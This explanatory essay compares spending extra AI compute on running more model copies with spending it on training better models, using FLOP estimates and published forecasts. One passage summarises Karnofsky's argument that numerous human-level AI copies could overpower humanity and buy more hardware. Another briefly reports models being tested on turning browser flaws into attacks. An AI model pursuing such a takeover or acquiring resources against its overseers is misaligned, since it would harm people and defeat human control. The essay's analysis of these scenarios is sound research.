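# More Copies or Better Models: Two Uses of Extra AI Compute

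## What extra compute can buy

The specialised computer chips that run artificial intelligence can be used either to build an AI model or to put a finished one to work. Suppose an operator, a company whose AI does paid work for customers, has earned enough to rent 10,000 more chips for the next six months. It could run its existing AI on them and take on more customers within days. It could keep the same customers and let the AI think longer about each job. Or it could use the chips to build a stronger model, which will earn nothing until it is finished. The best choice depends on what each option uses up and what the operator has afterwards.

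### Weights, training and inference

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and its behaviour depends on how strongly the units connect to one another. These connection strengths are numbers called weights, and a model often has hundreds of billions of them. ("Parameters" is a slightly broader term that includes a few other learned numbers, but the difference does not matter when estimating compute.) A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and predicts the next token.

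Training sets a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, describes two stages of training. In pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text and other data through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model, usually with less compute. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm shifts the weights towards behaviour that earned a reward. During inference, when somebody uses the model, the weights stay fixed and the network produces an answer one token at a time.

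A copy, or instance, is one running process that uses a given set of weights. An operator can load the same weights onto as many chips as it can rent, and each new copy starts with all the skill of the first. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and computing, calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, while running an instance takes only a few dozen. Nobody could justify spending that much to educate one person, because that person's skills couldn't be copied to anyone else.

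### What each purpose costs

Engineers count the work in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights on every token, two approximations go a long way. With $P$ parameters and $D$ training tokens,

$$C_{\text{training}} \approx 6 \times P \times D, \qquad C_{\text{inference}} \approx 2 \times P \text{ per token.}$$

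The estimates of two operations per weight to process a token and about six to train on one both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains the reasoning. To process a token, the network multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. This pass takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six, because it needs one calculation with respect to the weights and another with respect to the inputs.

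The approximations leave out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because they worked with passages of 1,024 tokens. By their formula, attention uses as much compute as everything else once the number of tokens reaches twelve times the network's width. For a network 10,000 units wide, that is 120,000 tokens. An AI agent on a long job can reach that length, so $2P$ understates the compute such jobs need.

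The operator can estimate how much compute its chips deliver by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of a chip and the share of that speed achieved in practice. The European Commission (2025) uses this method in its guidelines on how AI companies should estimate training compute for legal purposes. Its example for Nvidia's H100, a common chip, uses a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and a share of 50%. At those figures, 10,000 H100s deliver about $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP a day.

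Two models illustrate what the extra compute can do. Chinchilla, the subject of *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The larger model in the table is based on rough numbers from Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) for systems at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and is assumed to be dense.

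| | Chinchilla | GPT-4-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 1 trillion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Training compute | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| Time to train on 10,000 chips | 33 hours | 140 days |
| Tokens per second if the chips run it instead | 35 million | 2.5 million |

If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, the last row amounts to at most about 50,000 simultaneous copies of the larger model. A real operator would run far fewer. A chip has to fetch weights from memory and store each copy's record of the text so far, so its arithmetic units are often idle during inference. Jason Li's October 2026 estimate for Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* therefore starts from the supply of memory. Li found that the memory due to ship through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on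 efficient open models. The fivefold range for frontier models shows how uncertain such counts are.

Dividing one formula by the other shows that the compute that trains a model on $D$ tokens could instead generate $3D$ tokens with a model of the same size. The compute used in the larger model's 140 days of training could therefore generate 30 trillion tokens, or 30 billion answers of a thousand tokens each. (Forethought drops the constants 6 and 2 and gets ten billion.) The operator gives up those answers to train the new model, if it has customers who want them.

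Training compute and inference compute are also linked, because $P$ appears in both formulas. The standard recipe for extra training compute enlarges the model and its data by the same factor. Ten times as much training compute then means about three times the parameters, so every copy of the new model needs about three times as much compute per token. Developers have some freedom in how they divide training compute between model size and data. Chinchilla used roughly the same training compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. It performed better, and by the inference formula it needed a quarter as much compute per token.

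### Running and training

The simplest use of more chips is to run more copies at once, either on separate jobs or on parts of a large one. The operator can also use more compute on each job, by having the model write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers or make many attempts from which a checking procedure picks the best. This is called inference scaling, and it improves answers without changing the model's weights. Because both uses draw on the same chips, an operator that uses a hundred times the inference compute on each job can take on only 1% as many jobs, as Forethought points out. Inference scaling helps a lot with mathematics and programming, because a computer can often check the answer, but it helps little with questions that call for a quick, intuitive reply. The operator can adjust the amount of inference compute to suit each job, which it cannot do with pretraining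 compute.

More copies and longer reasoning both count as running, and the computation they use is inference compute. Neither alters the weights.

On the training side, the operator can pretrain a new model from scratch or apply reinforcement learning to the one it has. Reinforcement learning starts from weights that already work, so it usually takes less compute and can show results sooner. The operator can also run experiments, such as short trial runs that compare training methods or the generation of practice problems for a future model. These experiments may produce nothing a customer would pay for, but they belong with training because their value is in helping a later training run use less compute or get better results.

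A good deal of training consists of inference, so it is sensible to classify computation by its purpose, as running if it serves a customer's job and as training if it goes into better weights. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model has to attempt a task before anything can reward it. The clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind described in 2017. At each stage its network played 25,000 games against itself, using a search procedure that ran the network thousands of times to choose each move. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had favoured, and repeated the cycle with the improved network. Nearly every step of self-play was inference in the mechanical sense, but it counts as training because it was used to produce new weights.

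The European Commission defines training compute slightly differently. When a developer generates 100 samples of training data and keeps ten, the Commission generally counts the compute used to generate all 100. Developers can leave out evaluations and exploratory research whose only result is what the staff learn. The reported training figure can therefore be much lower than the total compute used to develop the better model.

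### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could surpass human beings, which are summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves when more of them join or when they organise themselves better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, just as people can do things other animals cannot. The guide compares these to a baker making a cake faster, making more cakes, or making better cakes. Bostrom was describing minds far above human level, but the distinction works just as well for an ordinary commercial model.

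Running more copies of a model increases collective ability. Copies suit work that can be divided into parts, such as answering a million separate customers, but are much less suited to problems in which each step depends on the one before. The guide gives the example of looking up a single fact on the internet. Someone working ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

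Better training improves the quality of a model's work, and no number of copies can make up for a skill that the weights lack entirely. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* noted that people could still do many tasks that AI systems could not, however much inference compute the systems had. The list of such tasks has since shrunk, largely because models improved, along with the software around them. This favours training when an operator's customers want tasks on that list done.

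Speed is the hardest of the three to get from more chips alone. Each token a model writes depends on the previous ones, so 10,000 chips cannot finish one chain of reasoning 10,000 times faster than one chip. Spreading a model over more chips speeds it up, but only to a point. Beyond that, the operator needs faster hardware or a smaller model of equal skill, which takes compute to train.

Longer reasoning does not fit neatly under any of the headings. A model that reasons for an hour does as much thinking as one sixty times faster would in a minute, but the customer has to wait the hour. Judged only by its answers, it can look like a higher-quality model. AlphaGo Zero's final network, choosing moves without search, had a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results. That is about the level of a human professional. With search, its rating was 5,185, far above any human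 player. The weights were the same, so the whole difference came from inference compute. Go is a favourable case because the rules determine who has won and a program can explore millions of positions without interacting with the outside world.

Bostrom also argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. Enough copies working as researchers might find out how to train a better model, and a better model might design software that lets the same chips run more copies. An operator that starts with either may therefore end up with both, but the time and money required depend on which it starts with.

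### The resource loop

The operator paid for its 10,000 chips out of earnings, and how it uses them will affect what it can rent next. In this resource loop, AI work earns money, the money buys compute, and the compute produces more AI work. Forethought describes a version that relies only on running models, in which the first AI systems to match human workers cost much less than wages and their owners spend the profit on renting chips for more copies. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), published in January 2026 by OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes a version that includes training, in which compute leads to stronger models, stronger models to better products and wider use, and wider use to revenue that pays for more compute. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electrical power it draws, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and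 about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Both roughly tripled each year, which is consistent with a loop, but the figures don't show which drove the other, and investors' money paid for part of the growth. The figures also don't separate the chips that served customers from those that trained the next model.

The operator has to decide how to split extra compute between running more copies and training a better model, based on which makes the resource loop grow faster. Running more copies brings in money soonest, as long as there are customers for the extra work. Training delays the income and may disappoint, but if it succeeds, it makes every copy the operator runs afterwards more valuable, including copies on chips it has yet to rent.

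## The case for running more copies

An operator that wants more work from its AI needs only more chips. Loading the trained weights onto another machine takes no research, and if the current copies write good software or handle insurance claims well, the next thousand will too. A training run is riskier because it can overrun its budget or produce a model that customers like no better than the old one.

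An operator can also add copies a few at a time. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and runs ten copies, each copy costs 20 cents an hour, and adding another is profitable as long as some customer will pay more than that for an hour of its work. If demand drops, the operator can stop renting the chips and keep what it has already earned from the copies' work, whereas an operator that abandons a training run halfway may have nothing to sell.

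Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the economics of advanced AI, points out in an interview (*Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*) that copying software is free, while each additional piece of hardware costs money. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that twice the inference compute runs twice as many models, which on a naive view should earn almost twice the revenue. Both expect training to add further gains, so neither argues for copies alone. But the gain from copies is much easier to predict because, with enough customers, it is just the revenue per copy multiplied by the number of extra copies.

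### The central calculation

Consider a model with $10^{11}$ (100 billion) parameters and $10^{13}$ (10 trillion) training tokens. By the approximation of six operations per parameter per token, training it takes

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Running the model takes $2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token, so the same compute yields $3 \times 10^{13}$ tokens of inference. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second for 90 days produces about $3.9 \times 10^{8}$ tokens, so the compute is enough to run about 77,000 copies for the full 90 days. Each copy works through nights and weekends, for a total of 2,160 hours, compared with roughly 500 for a full-time employee over the same period.

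More generally, since training on $D$ tokens takes as much compute as generating $3D$, the number of copies that can write $r$ tokens a second for $T$ seconds is

$$N = \frac{3D}{rT}.$$

The number of copies that a training run's compute can support depends on the amount of training data, not the size of the model. Under the standard training recipe, a run with a hundred times the compute uses about ten times the data to train a model about ten times as large. That compute could then run about ten times as many copies of the larger model. This is a large part of why forecasts about future AI include such large populations of copies.

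The calculation overstates how many copies can run at once, because it assumes that chips perform as many operations per second when running a model as when training one. At half their peak speed, as in the European Commission's example, about 1,560 H100s would deliver $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in 90 days. Each chip would have to serve about 50 copies. The weights alone take up 100 gigabytes at one byte each, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the operator might spread the model over a server of eight chips. After loading the weights, the server would have about 540 gigabytes left for some 400 copies, or 1.4 gigabytes for each copy's record of its text so far. A copy deep in a long job can need many times that, in which case the operator has to run fewer copies at once.

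If the chips reached only a fifth of their training efficiency when running the copies, the number of copies would fall from 77,000 to about 15,000. The token budget also has to cover the text the copies read, which is most of the total for an agent working through a large body of documents. Even so, several thousand copies working without breaks is a large workforce for the compute used to train one fairly modest model.

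### How large a population

Holden Karnofsky got a much larger number from the same kind of calculation in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes. He thought that AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity through numbers if they tried. Adapting figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much compute human-level AI might need, he assumed that such a system would take $10^{30}$ FLOP to train and $10^{14}$ FLOP a second to run. The training compute could then run one copy for $10^{16}$ seconds, or about 300 million years, or it could run 300 million copies for one year. That is roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware, which Karnofsky thought might quickly bring their number into the billions.

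In the smaller example, 77,000 copies working for 90 days do about 19,000 years of work. Karnofsky's total is about 17,000 times as large, because his training run uses about 170,000 times as much compute, while each of his copies needs ten times as much to run. His larger total therefore depends almost entirely on the size of that training run, which may be out of reach for a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect limits on electrical power to stop the growth of training runs at around $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, a fifth of what Karnofsky assumed.

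*From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, forecast that by 2027 a leading AI company could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. His estimate starts from the number of chips. He assumed a company would have tens of millions, each renting for a dollar an hour. At the price of GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, that money would buy about a trillion tokens an hour. He guessed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, which gave him some 200 million human equivalents. He then set aside half the chips for experiments, leaving about 100 million.

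Starting from a market price helps because the price already reflects how inefficiently real chips run models. The guess about human thought is much less certain, and the headcount depends directly on it. If people think at 100 tokens a minute, a copy writing 50 tokens a second counts as 30 people, and the 77,000 copies count as 2.3 million people with no added chips. Converting tokens to workers this way also assumes that the tokens are about as useful as human thoughts.

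MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the population of AI researchers could grow about 25-fold a year. They multiply growth of about 2.5-fold a year in the compute available for inference by a roughly tenfold annual fall in the cost of running a model at a given level of ability. As evidence of the falling cost, they note that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, while a faster and better model cost about 4 cents by early 2025. Human research effort, by comparison, grows about 4% a year. At 25-fold a year, a population of 100,000 AI researchers would overtake the world's roughly ten million human researchers in less than eighteen months.

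However, only the 2.5-fold part of this growth comes from adding inference compute. The cheap model of 2025 was a different model from GPT-3.5, and someone had to train it. MacAskill and Moorhouse support the tenfold figure by noting that doubling effective training compute (compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) roughly halves the cost of running a model of given ability. An operator that kept its old weights would see its number of copies grow about 2.5-fold a year, plus any gains from better serving software. That is still very fast compared with the growth of any human workforce. But the 25-fold figure combines the effects of copying and training, so it is weak evidence for copying alone.

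MacAskill and Moorhouse think even 25-fold probably understates the growth in useful work, because an operator doesn't have to turn every improvement into more copies. It could run fewer but smarter models, or let each one reason for longer, and presumably would wherever that produced more useful work.

### Superhuman through numbers

Most of these estimates treat copies as a larger supply of ordinary labour. A more ambitious claim is that enough human-level copies, working together, could do what no group of people can. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mainly at Google DeepMind, examines this possibility. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. It suggests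 tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years as a rough standard for the groups an ASI would outperform.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that running more instances of a model makes none of them smarter, but argue that the organisation they form could do more than any one of them. If individual models stop improving at about human level while compute continues to grow, operators could run millions of human-level systems within a few years. These systems could divide up large problems as companies and research institutes do. If such groups become superhuman, more compute is enough to reach superintelligence, even though no single instance is a genius. On this argument, the number of instances matters most when training has stopped producing better models.

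The report's first version illustrated the growth with an operator who starts with 1,000 copies and multiplies them tenfold each year. The operator would have 10,000 copies after one year and 100 million after five. The third version drops this example but keeps the argument, and it calls a future in which AI stops improving but becomes cheap and plentiful "Cognitive Industrialization".

The tenfold rate has the same weakness as the 25-fold one. Genewein and colleagues multiply annual improvement in hardware (1.5-fold), growth in investment (2.5-fold) and improvement in algorithmic efficiency (threefold), then round down to ten. The figure for algorithms measures how much less compute it takes to train a model to a given standard, so an operator with fixed weights would not benefit from it directly. With hardware and investment alone, 1,000 copies would grow 3.75-fold a year and reach about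 740,000 in five years rather than 100 million.

Copies have advantages that a human organisation lacks. An operator can prepare one instance of a model for a specialised job, then copy its memory along with its weights to start thousands that know everything the first one learned. The operator can halt them when the job is over and lose nothing. Copies can also communicate much faster than people. A human chief executive has to work through layers of managers because nobody can talk to ten thousand people, but an AI in that position could exchange messages with every worker directly. Genewein and colleagues suggest that this would allow flatter organisations with less bureaucracy.

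Speed of expansion matters in research too. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Educating that many people takes years. An organisation with capable artificial researchers could run 20 times as many within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. The new researchers would still need equipment for physical experiments and would have to wait for the results.

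Genewein and colleagues think it likely that large enough groups of human-level systems would be superhuman, at least in how much they could do. But they leave open which kinds of task such groups can do better than their members, and how to organise them. Human groups benefit from members who know different things and think differently, and copies of one model may offer much less of that variety. The report establishes superhuman collectives as a serious possibility, but it doesn't show that they are the best use of the chips, because it leaves open whether an extra unit of compute adds more intelligence as further copies or as a larger model.

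### Trading number for speed

An operator that has more copies than it can use can run fewer of them faster. Chips normally write text for many copies at once. In each pass, they read the model's weights from memory once and use them to compute the next token for every copy in the batch. With smaller batches, or with the model spread over more chips, each pass takes less time, so each copy writes faster. But the chips then spend more of their time reading weights and passing results to one another, so they produce less text in total.

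Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, estimated the terms of this exchange, and Aschenbrenner used his result. An operator can give up $k^3$ copies to get one that runs $k^2$ times as fast. Since $k^3$ copies at the original speed produce $k$ times as much text as the single fast one, the operator keeps only $1/k$ of its total output. Applied to the 77,000 copies, the rule gives these figures:

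| $k$ | Copies | Tokens a second, each | Share of total output kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77,000 | 50 | all |
| 2 | 9,600 | 200 | a half |
| 3 | 2,900 | 450 | a third |
| 5 | 620 | 1,250 | a fifth |

A job that needs ten million tokens of reasoning, with each step depending on the one before, takes about 56 hours at 50 tokens a second, however many other copies are available. At 1,250 tokens a second, it takes a little over two hours. The operator would have to charge five times as much per token at the higher speed to earn the same from its chips, but a customer with an urgent problem might well pay that. Aschenbrenner applied the rule to his imagined research workforce and got about a million researchers working at a hundred times human speed, instead of 100 million at about five times human speed.

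Steinhardt's rule comes from a theoretical analysis of how to divide a network's calculations among chips, so the tradeoff may be worse on real hardware. The rule also covers only the time a model spends generating text. A faster copy doesn't shorten a two-day laboratory test or the wait for a human client's reply. Still, an operator who buys enough compute to run many copies can use the same chips to run fewer, faster ones when that suits the job, so the case for running more copies depends less on having work that divides neatly.

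### What the existing model must already do

All these arguments assume that a highly capable model has already been trained. Karnofsky assumes a system that can do anything a remote worker can do. Aschenbrenner assumes an AI as good as an expert researcher, and Genewein and colleagues start from AGI. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply their growth rate from when AI contributes as much to research as people do. None of these arguments shows that copying a less capable model would have the same effect.

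A commercial operator can use a model with much less than human-level ability. The model must do some kind of work well enough for customers to pay more than the chips cost, and there must be more demand for that work than the current copies can meet. The model doesn't have to be reliable if failures are easy to catch. Suppose it completes 60% of the software repairs that customers send, and an automatic test identifies the rest. Twice as many copies will complete twice as many repairs, and the operator can return the failures without charge.

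Running more copies does not help with work the model cannot do at all. If the model fails every time it tries to design a bridge, 77,000 copies will produce 77,000 bad designs. The copies may also miss the flaws in one another's designs, since they share the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes.

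## The case for training better models

An operator whose model fails every time it tries to design a bridge needs a better model. Training also helps when the existing model already does useful work, because one training run improves every copy and can make each copy cheaper to run.

### Skill that numbers cannot supply

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a test can recognise a correct solution. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

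$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is one in a thousand, about 700 attempts give an even chance of success. Under the strict form of a skill threshold, $p$ is zero and no number of attempts will help. Dividing up the problem won't help either if one of the parts is beyond every worker.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, however many of them worked on it, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. Some people probably can't understand it either. With unlimited time and paper, such a person could simulate a great mathematician's brain by hand and still not understand the subject.

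Yudkowsky's main example of a skilled person beating a larger group is a chess match that Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a team anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months, although the voters together had thousands of times as many brain cells. But the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, so he could follow its thinking without revealing his own. The team also played far better than its best individual members could alone. Most of the voters were much weaker than those members, whereas copies of one model all have the same skill.

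Organisations often achieve what no member could, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody discovers and exploits electricity alone. He also presents the opposing argument that people outdo chimpanzees mainly because there are more people and they can share what they learn, so smarter individuals might add much less than the gap between the species suggests. He replies that humans probably have not crossed every important threshold. The central question is whether a problem can be divided into parts that somebody can do. Dividing the work can overcome members' lack of time or knowledge, but a thousand people who cannot follow linear algebra will not produce a proof that depends on understanding it.

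The chimpanzee comparison is also better evidence for good algorithms than for large training runs. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to how the brains work. But he thinks better algorithms also made extra brain tissue more valuable. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and if more thinking had stopped being useful, each improvement in its algorithms would have led to a smaller brain.

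In practice, an apparent threshold may only be a very low success rate. Anthropic had its Claude Opus 4.6 model try several hundred times to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. The attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two successes. A newer model, Mythos Preview, produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. At the older model's success rate, 181 attacks would cost about $360,000, and perhaps much more if its two successes came from unusually easy cases. More copies of the older model could therefore have made up some of the difference, but at a very high price.

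In mathematics, repeated runs seem to come closer to a hard limit. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, published in October 2025, analysed 16 runs of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. One run solved 27% of them, and the 16 together solved 49%. The first doubling of the number of runs added 6.9 percentage points and the fourth added 4.0, with each gain about one point smaller than the last. If that pattern continued, further runs would add about six points, leaving more than 40% of the problems unsolved.

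These counts also apply only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) found that extra attempts keep turning up correct answers, but soon stop helping when the most common answer is the one chosen. If a model's most common answer is wrong, more copies make that answer more likely to win the vote.

### One run upgrades every copy

If a training run raises the output of each copy by 20%, an operator with 1,000 copies gains the equivalent of 200 more copies. For the same training cost, an operator with a million copies gains the equivalent of 200,000 more.

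At the earlier example price of 20 cents an hour, a copy costs about $1,750 a year. The smaller operator could therefore get the same extra output by renting chips for $350,000 a year, while the larger one would have to spend $350 million. If the run costs $50 million, only the larger operator should pay for it. For a run that costs $F$, raises output by a fraction $g$ and stays useful for a year, training is cheaper than adding copies when the number of copies exceeds

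$$N = \frac{F}{g \times \text{annual cost of a copy}}.$$

These figures give about 143,000 copies. Yudkowsky makes the same point with the example of a $1 million innovation that improves all of a company's processes by 1%. It is a terrible investment for a $10 million company and a great one for a $1 billion company. Adding copies therefore makes the next training run more worthwhile.

The calculation assumes that each copy of the new model needs no more compute to run. But under the standard recipe, ten times the training compute produces a larger model, and the same chips can run only a third as many copies. If each copy does only 20% more work, total output falls by about 60%. The argument is strongest when the operator improves the weights without enlarging the model, through reinforcement learning or longer pretraining. Like the argument for adding copies, it also depends on there being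 customers for the extra output.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year, through open-weight models. An operator that can wait may therefore get much of the improvement almost free, without training a model itself. An operator that trains its own model is paying to have the improvement before its competitors do. How much that lead is worth depends on the market.

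### Smaller models that do the same work

Training can also increase the number of copies, because a small model trained on more text can match a larger one, as Chinchilla showed. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calculates which combination of model size and training data takes the least compute over a model's lifetime. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model trained by the standard recipe and expects to run 10 trillion tokens through it. The developer should instead train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data. By the usual approximations, training takes 29% more compute, but each token takes 55% less to process. Total compute falls by 28%, and the same inference compute can run 2.2 times as many copies of equal quality.

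If a model will process far fewer tokens in use than in training, the standard recipe is still close to the best choice. To check that long training works, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters. The models kept improving even at extreme ratios of data to size, up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest. But they improved more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary runs predicted, so the calculated savings are probably too high when the recommended training is very long.

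If the operator makes several attempts at each task, the best model may be smaller still. One pass through a 70-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 70 passes through a one-billion-parameter model. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) chose model size, training data and number of attempts together. Using results from 106 small models, they predicted that the best model would be much smaller than the standard recipe recommends and trained on far more data per parameter. They then trained models of this kind, which did better than standard ones at the same inference budget. However, all their models had under a billion parameters, the tasks were simple, and they counted a task as solved if any attempt was correct.

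Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, expected larger models to make better use of a big inference budget on harder tasks. A small model may lose track of a long argument or miss patterns that a larger one would recognise. Even so, Erdil estimated that leading models had shrunk about tenfold since GPT-4, from 1.8 trillion parameters to around 200 billion for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He attributed this partly to longer training and partly to distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Distillation makes copies cheaper to run, but a developer must first train the large model.

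Some abilities are easier to fit into a smaller model than others. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) describes a steady rise in how much models can do per parameter, as developers improve their data and methods. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested whether this holds for factual knowledge, using some 1,300 questions about facts ranging from famous to very obscure. Among 100 models with published weights, newer ones showed no more factual knowledge than older ones of the same size. A model can apply one general method of reasoning to many problems, but it has to store each obscure fact separately, such as the founding year of a little-known university, and it can hold only about two to four bits of such information per parameter. A smaller model can therefore replace a larger one on jobs that mostly need reasoning, or where it can look up the facts, but not on jobs that depend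 on facts stored in the model.

### How the gains might divide

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates how a large improvement in AI might be divided among speed, number of copies and skill. He imagines a company whose AI has just taken over all its AI research. He guesses that over the following year, the AI would find better algorithms that improve the company's models as much as a millionfold increase in compute would have with the old algorithms.

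For each order of magnitude, Greenblatt thinks the company could get three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher among human professionals. Going from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 50th-best would be a twentyfold rise in rank. Beyond the best human, he extends the scale by imagining more Earths, so that ten times better than first place means the best person on ten Earths. With his rounding, six orders of magnitude have this effect:

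| | When AI takes over the research | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed, compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Copies multiplied by speed | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Skill at AI research | about the 10th-best human | the best person on 10 million Earths |

Greenblatt calculates the starting speed by multiplying a factor of three for working without rest, five for raw speed, two for better coordination and two for using faster models or less reasoning where possible, then rounding 60 down to 50. He expects the company to want more copies as well as smarter ones, because some work benefits more from extra workers than from extra intelligence. Fitting several generations of models into a year would also require short training runs, which favour smaller models.

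Greenblatt thinks rank understates progress beyond the human range, so he prefers to measure skill in standard deviations. In a profession of two million people, someone two standard deviations above the median ranks about 50,000th, and someone five above is slightly better than the best. He estimates a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude of effective compute, so the AI would finish the year roughly six standard deviations beyond the best human. His evidence includes exams on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by between 0.5 and 1.9 standard deviations, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. A comparison of human brain size with IQ suggests larger gains, but he gives it less weight. Greenblatt calls this analysis speculative. The exam scores all fall within the human range, and in some fields, being far better than the best person may not help much.

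Greenblatt has clarified that these estimates are for better algorithms, not added chips. Some new methods make a model faster or cheaper to run without making it smarter, so research on algorithms tends to bring gains of all three kinds. He thinks a company that pursued skill alone would gain only slightly more, perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations per order of magnitude. An operator that used ten times as many chips to train a model with standard methods could run fewer copies on its other chips, whereas the company in Greenblatt's estimates can run three times as many. His figures are therefore better evidence for spending compute on experiments that might improve training methods than for making the next run larger. He also expects lower returns now than after AI takes over the research.

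### The scaling paradox

The main objection to training is that its measured benefits grow very slowly. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this case in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), using the original scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues. Those laws relate compute to a model's test loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The compute required grows as the 20th power of the factor by which the loss falls, so halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million ($2^{20}$) times as much compute.

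Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given result, but Ord argues that they don't make the curve less steep. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Ord sees a similar pattern in OpenAI's mathematics results for its o1 model, where each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. This held for both training and inference compute, so the objection also applies to longer reasoning. It doesn't apply to running more copies on separate jobs, as long as there are enough jobs.

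Total loss makes the returns look worse than they are, because some of it comes from the unpredictability of language and no amount of training can remove it. The Chinchilla formula, as Sardana and colleagues give it, separates this part from the rest:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{P^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The first term is fixed, while the other two shrink as the developer adds parameters ($P$) and training tokens ($D$). If the developer balances parameters and tokens well, halving the removable part takes about 90 times as much compute. With the values that Sardana and colleagues fitted to their own runs, it takes about 840 times as much. Both figures are far below a million, but they are still large increases in compute.

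Customers pay for finished work, though, not for low test loss. Ord accepts that the real-world benefits may grow much faster than the technical measures, and that profits could grow faster than the compute. Sardana and colleagues found some evidence for this in their small models, where each further reduction in loss brought a larger gain in accuracy on a broad set of tests.

Long jobs could magnify small improvements further. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that completes each step of a job correctly with probability $p$ and never recovers from a mistake. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

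$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

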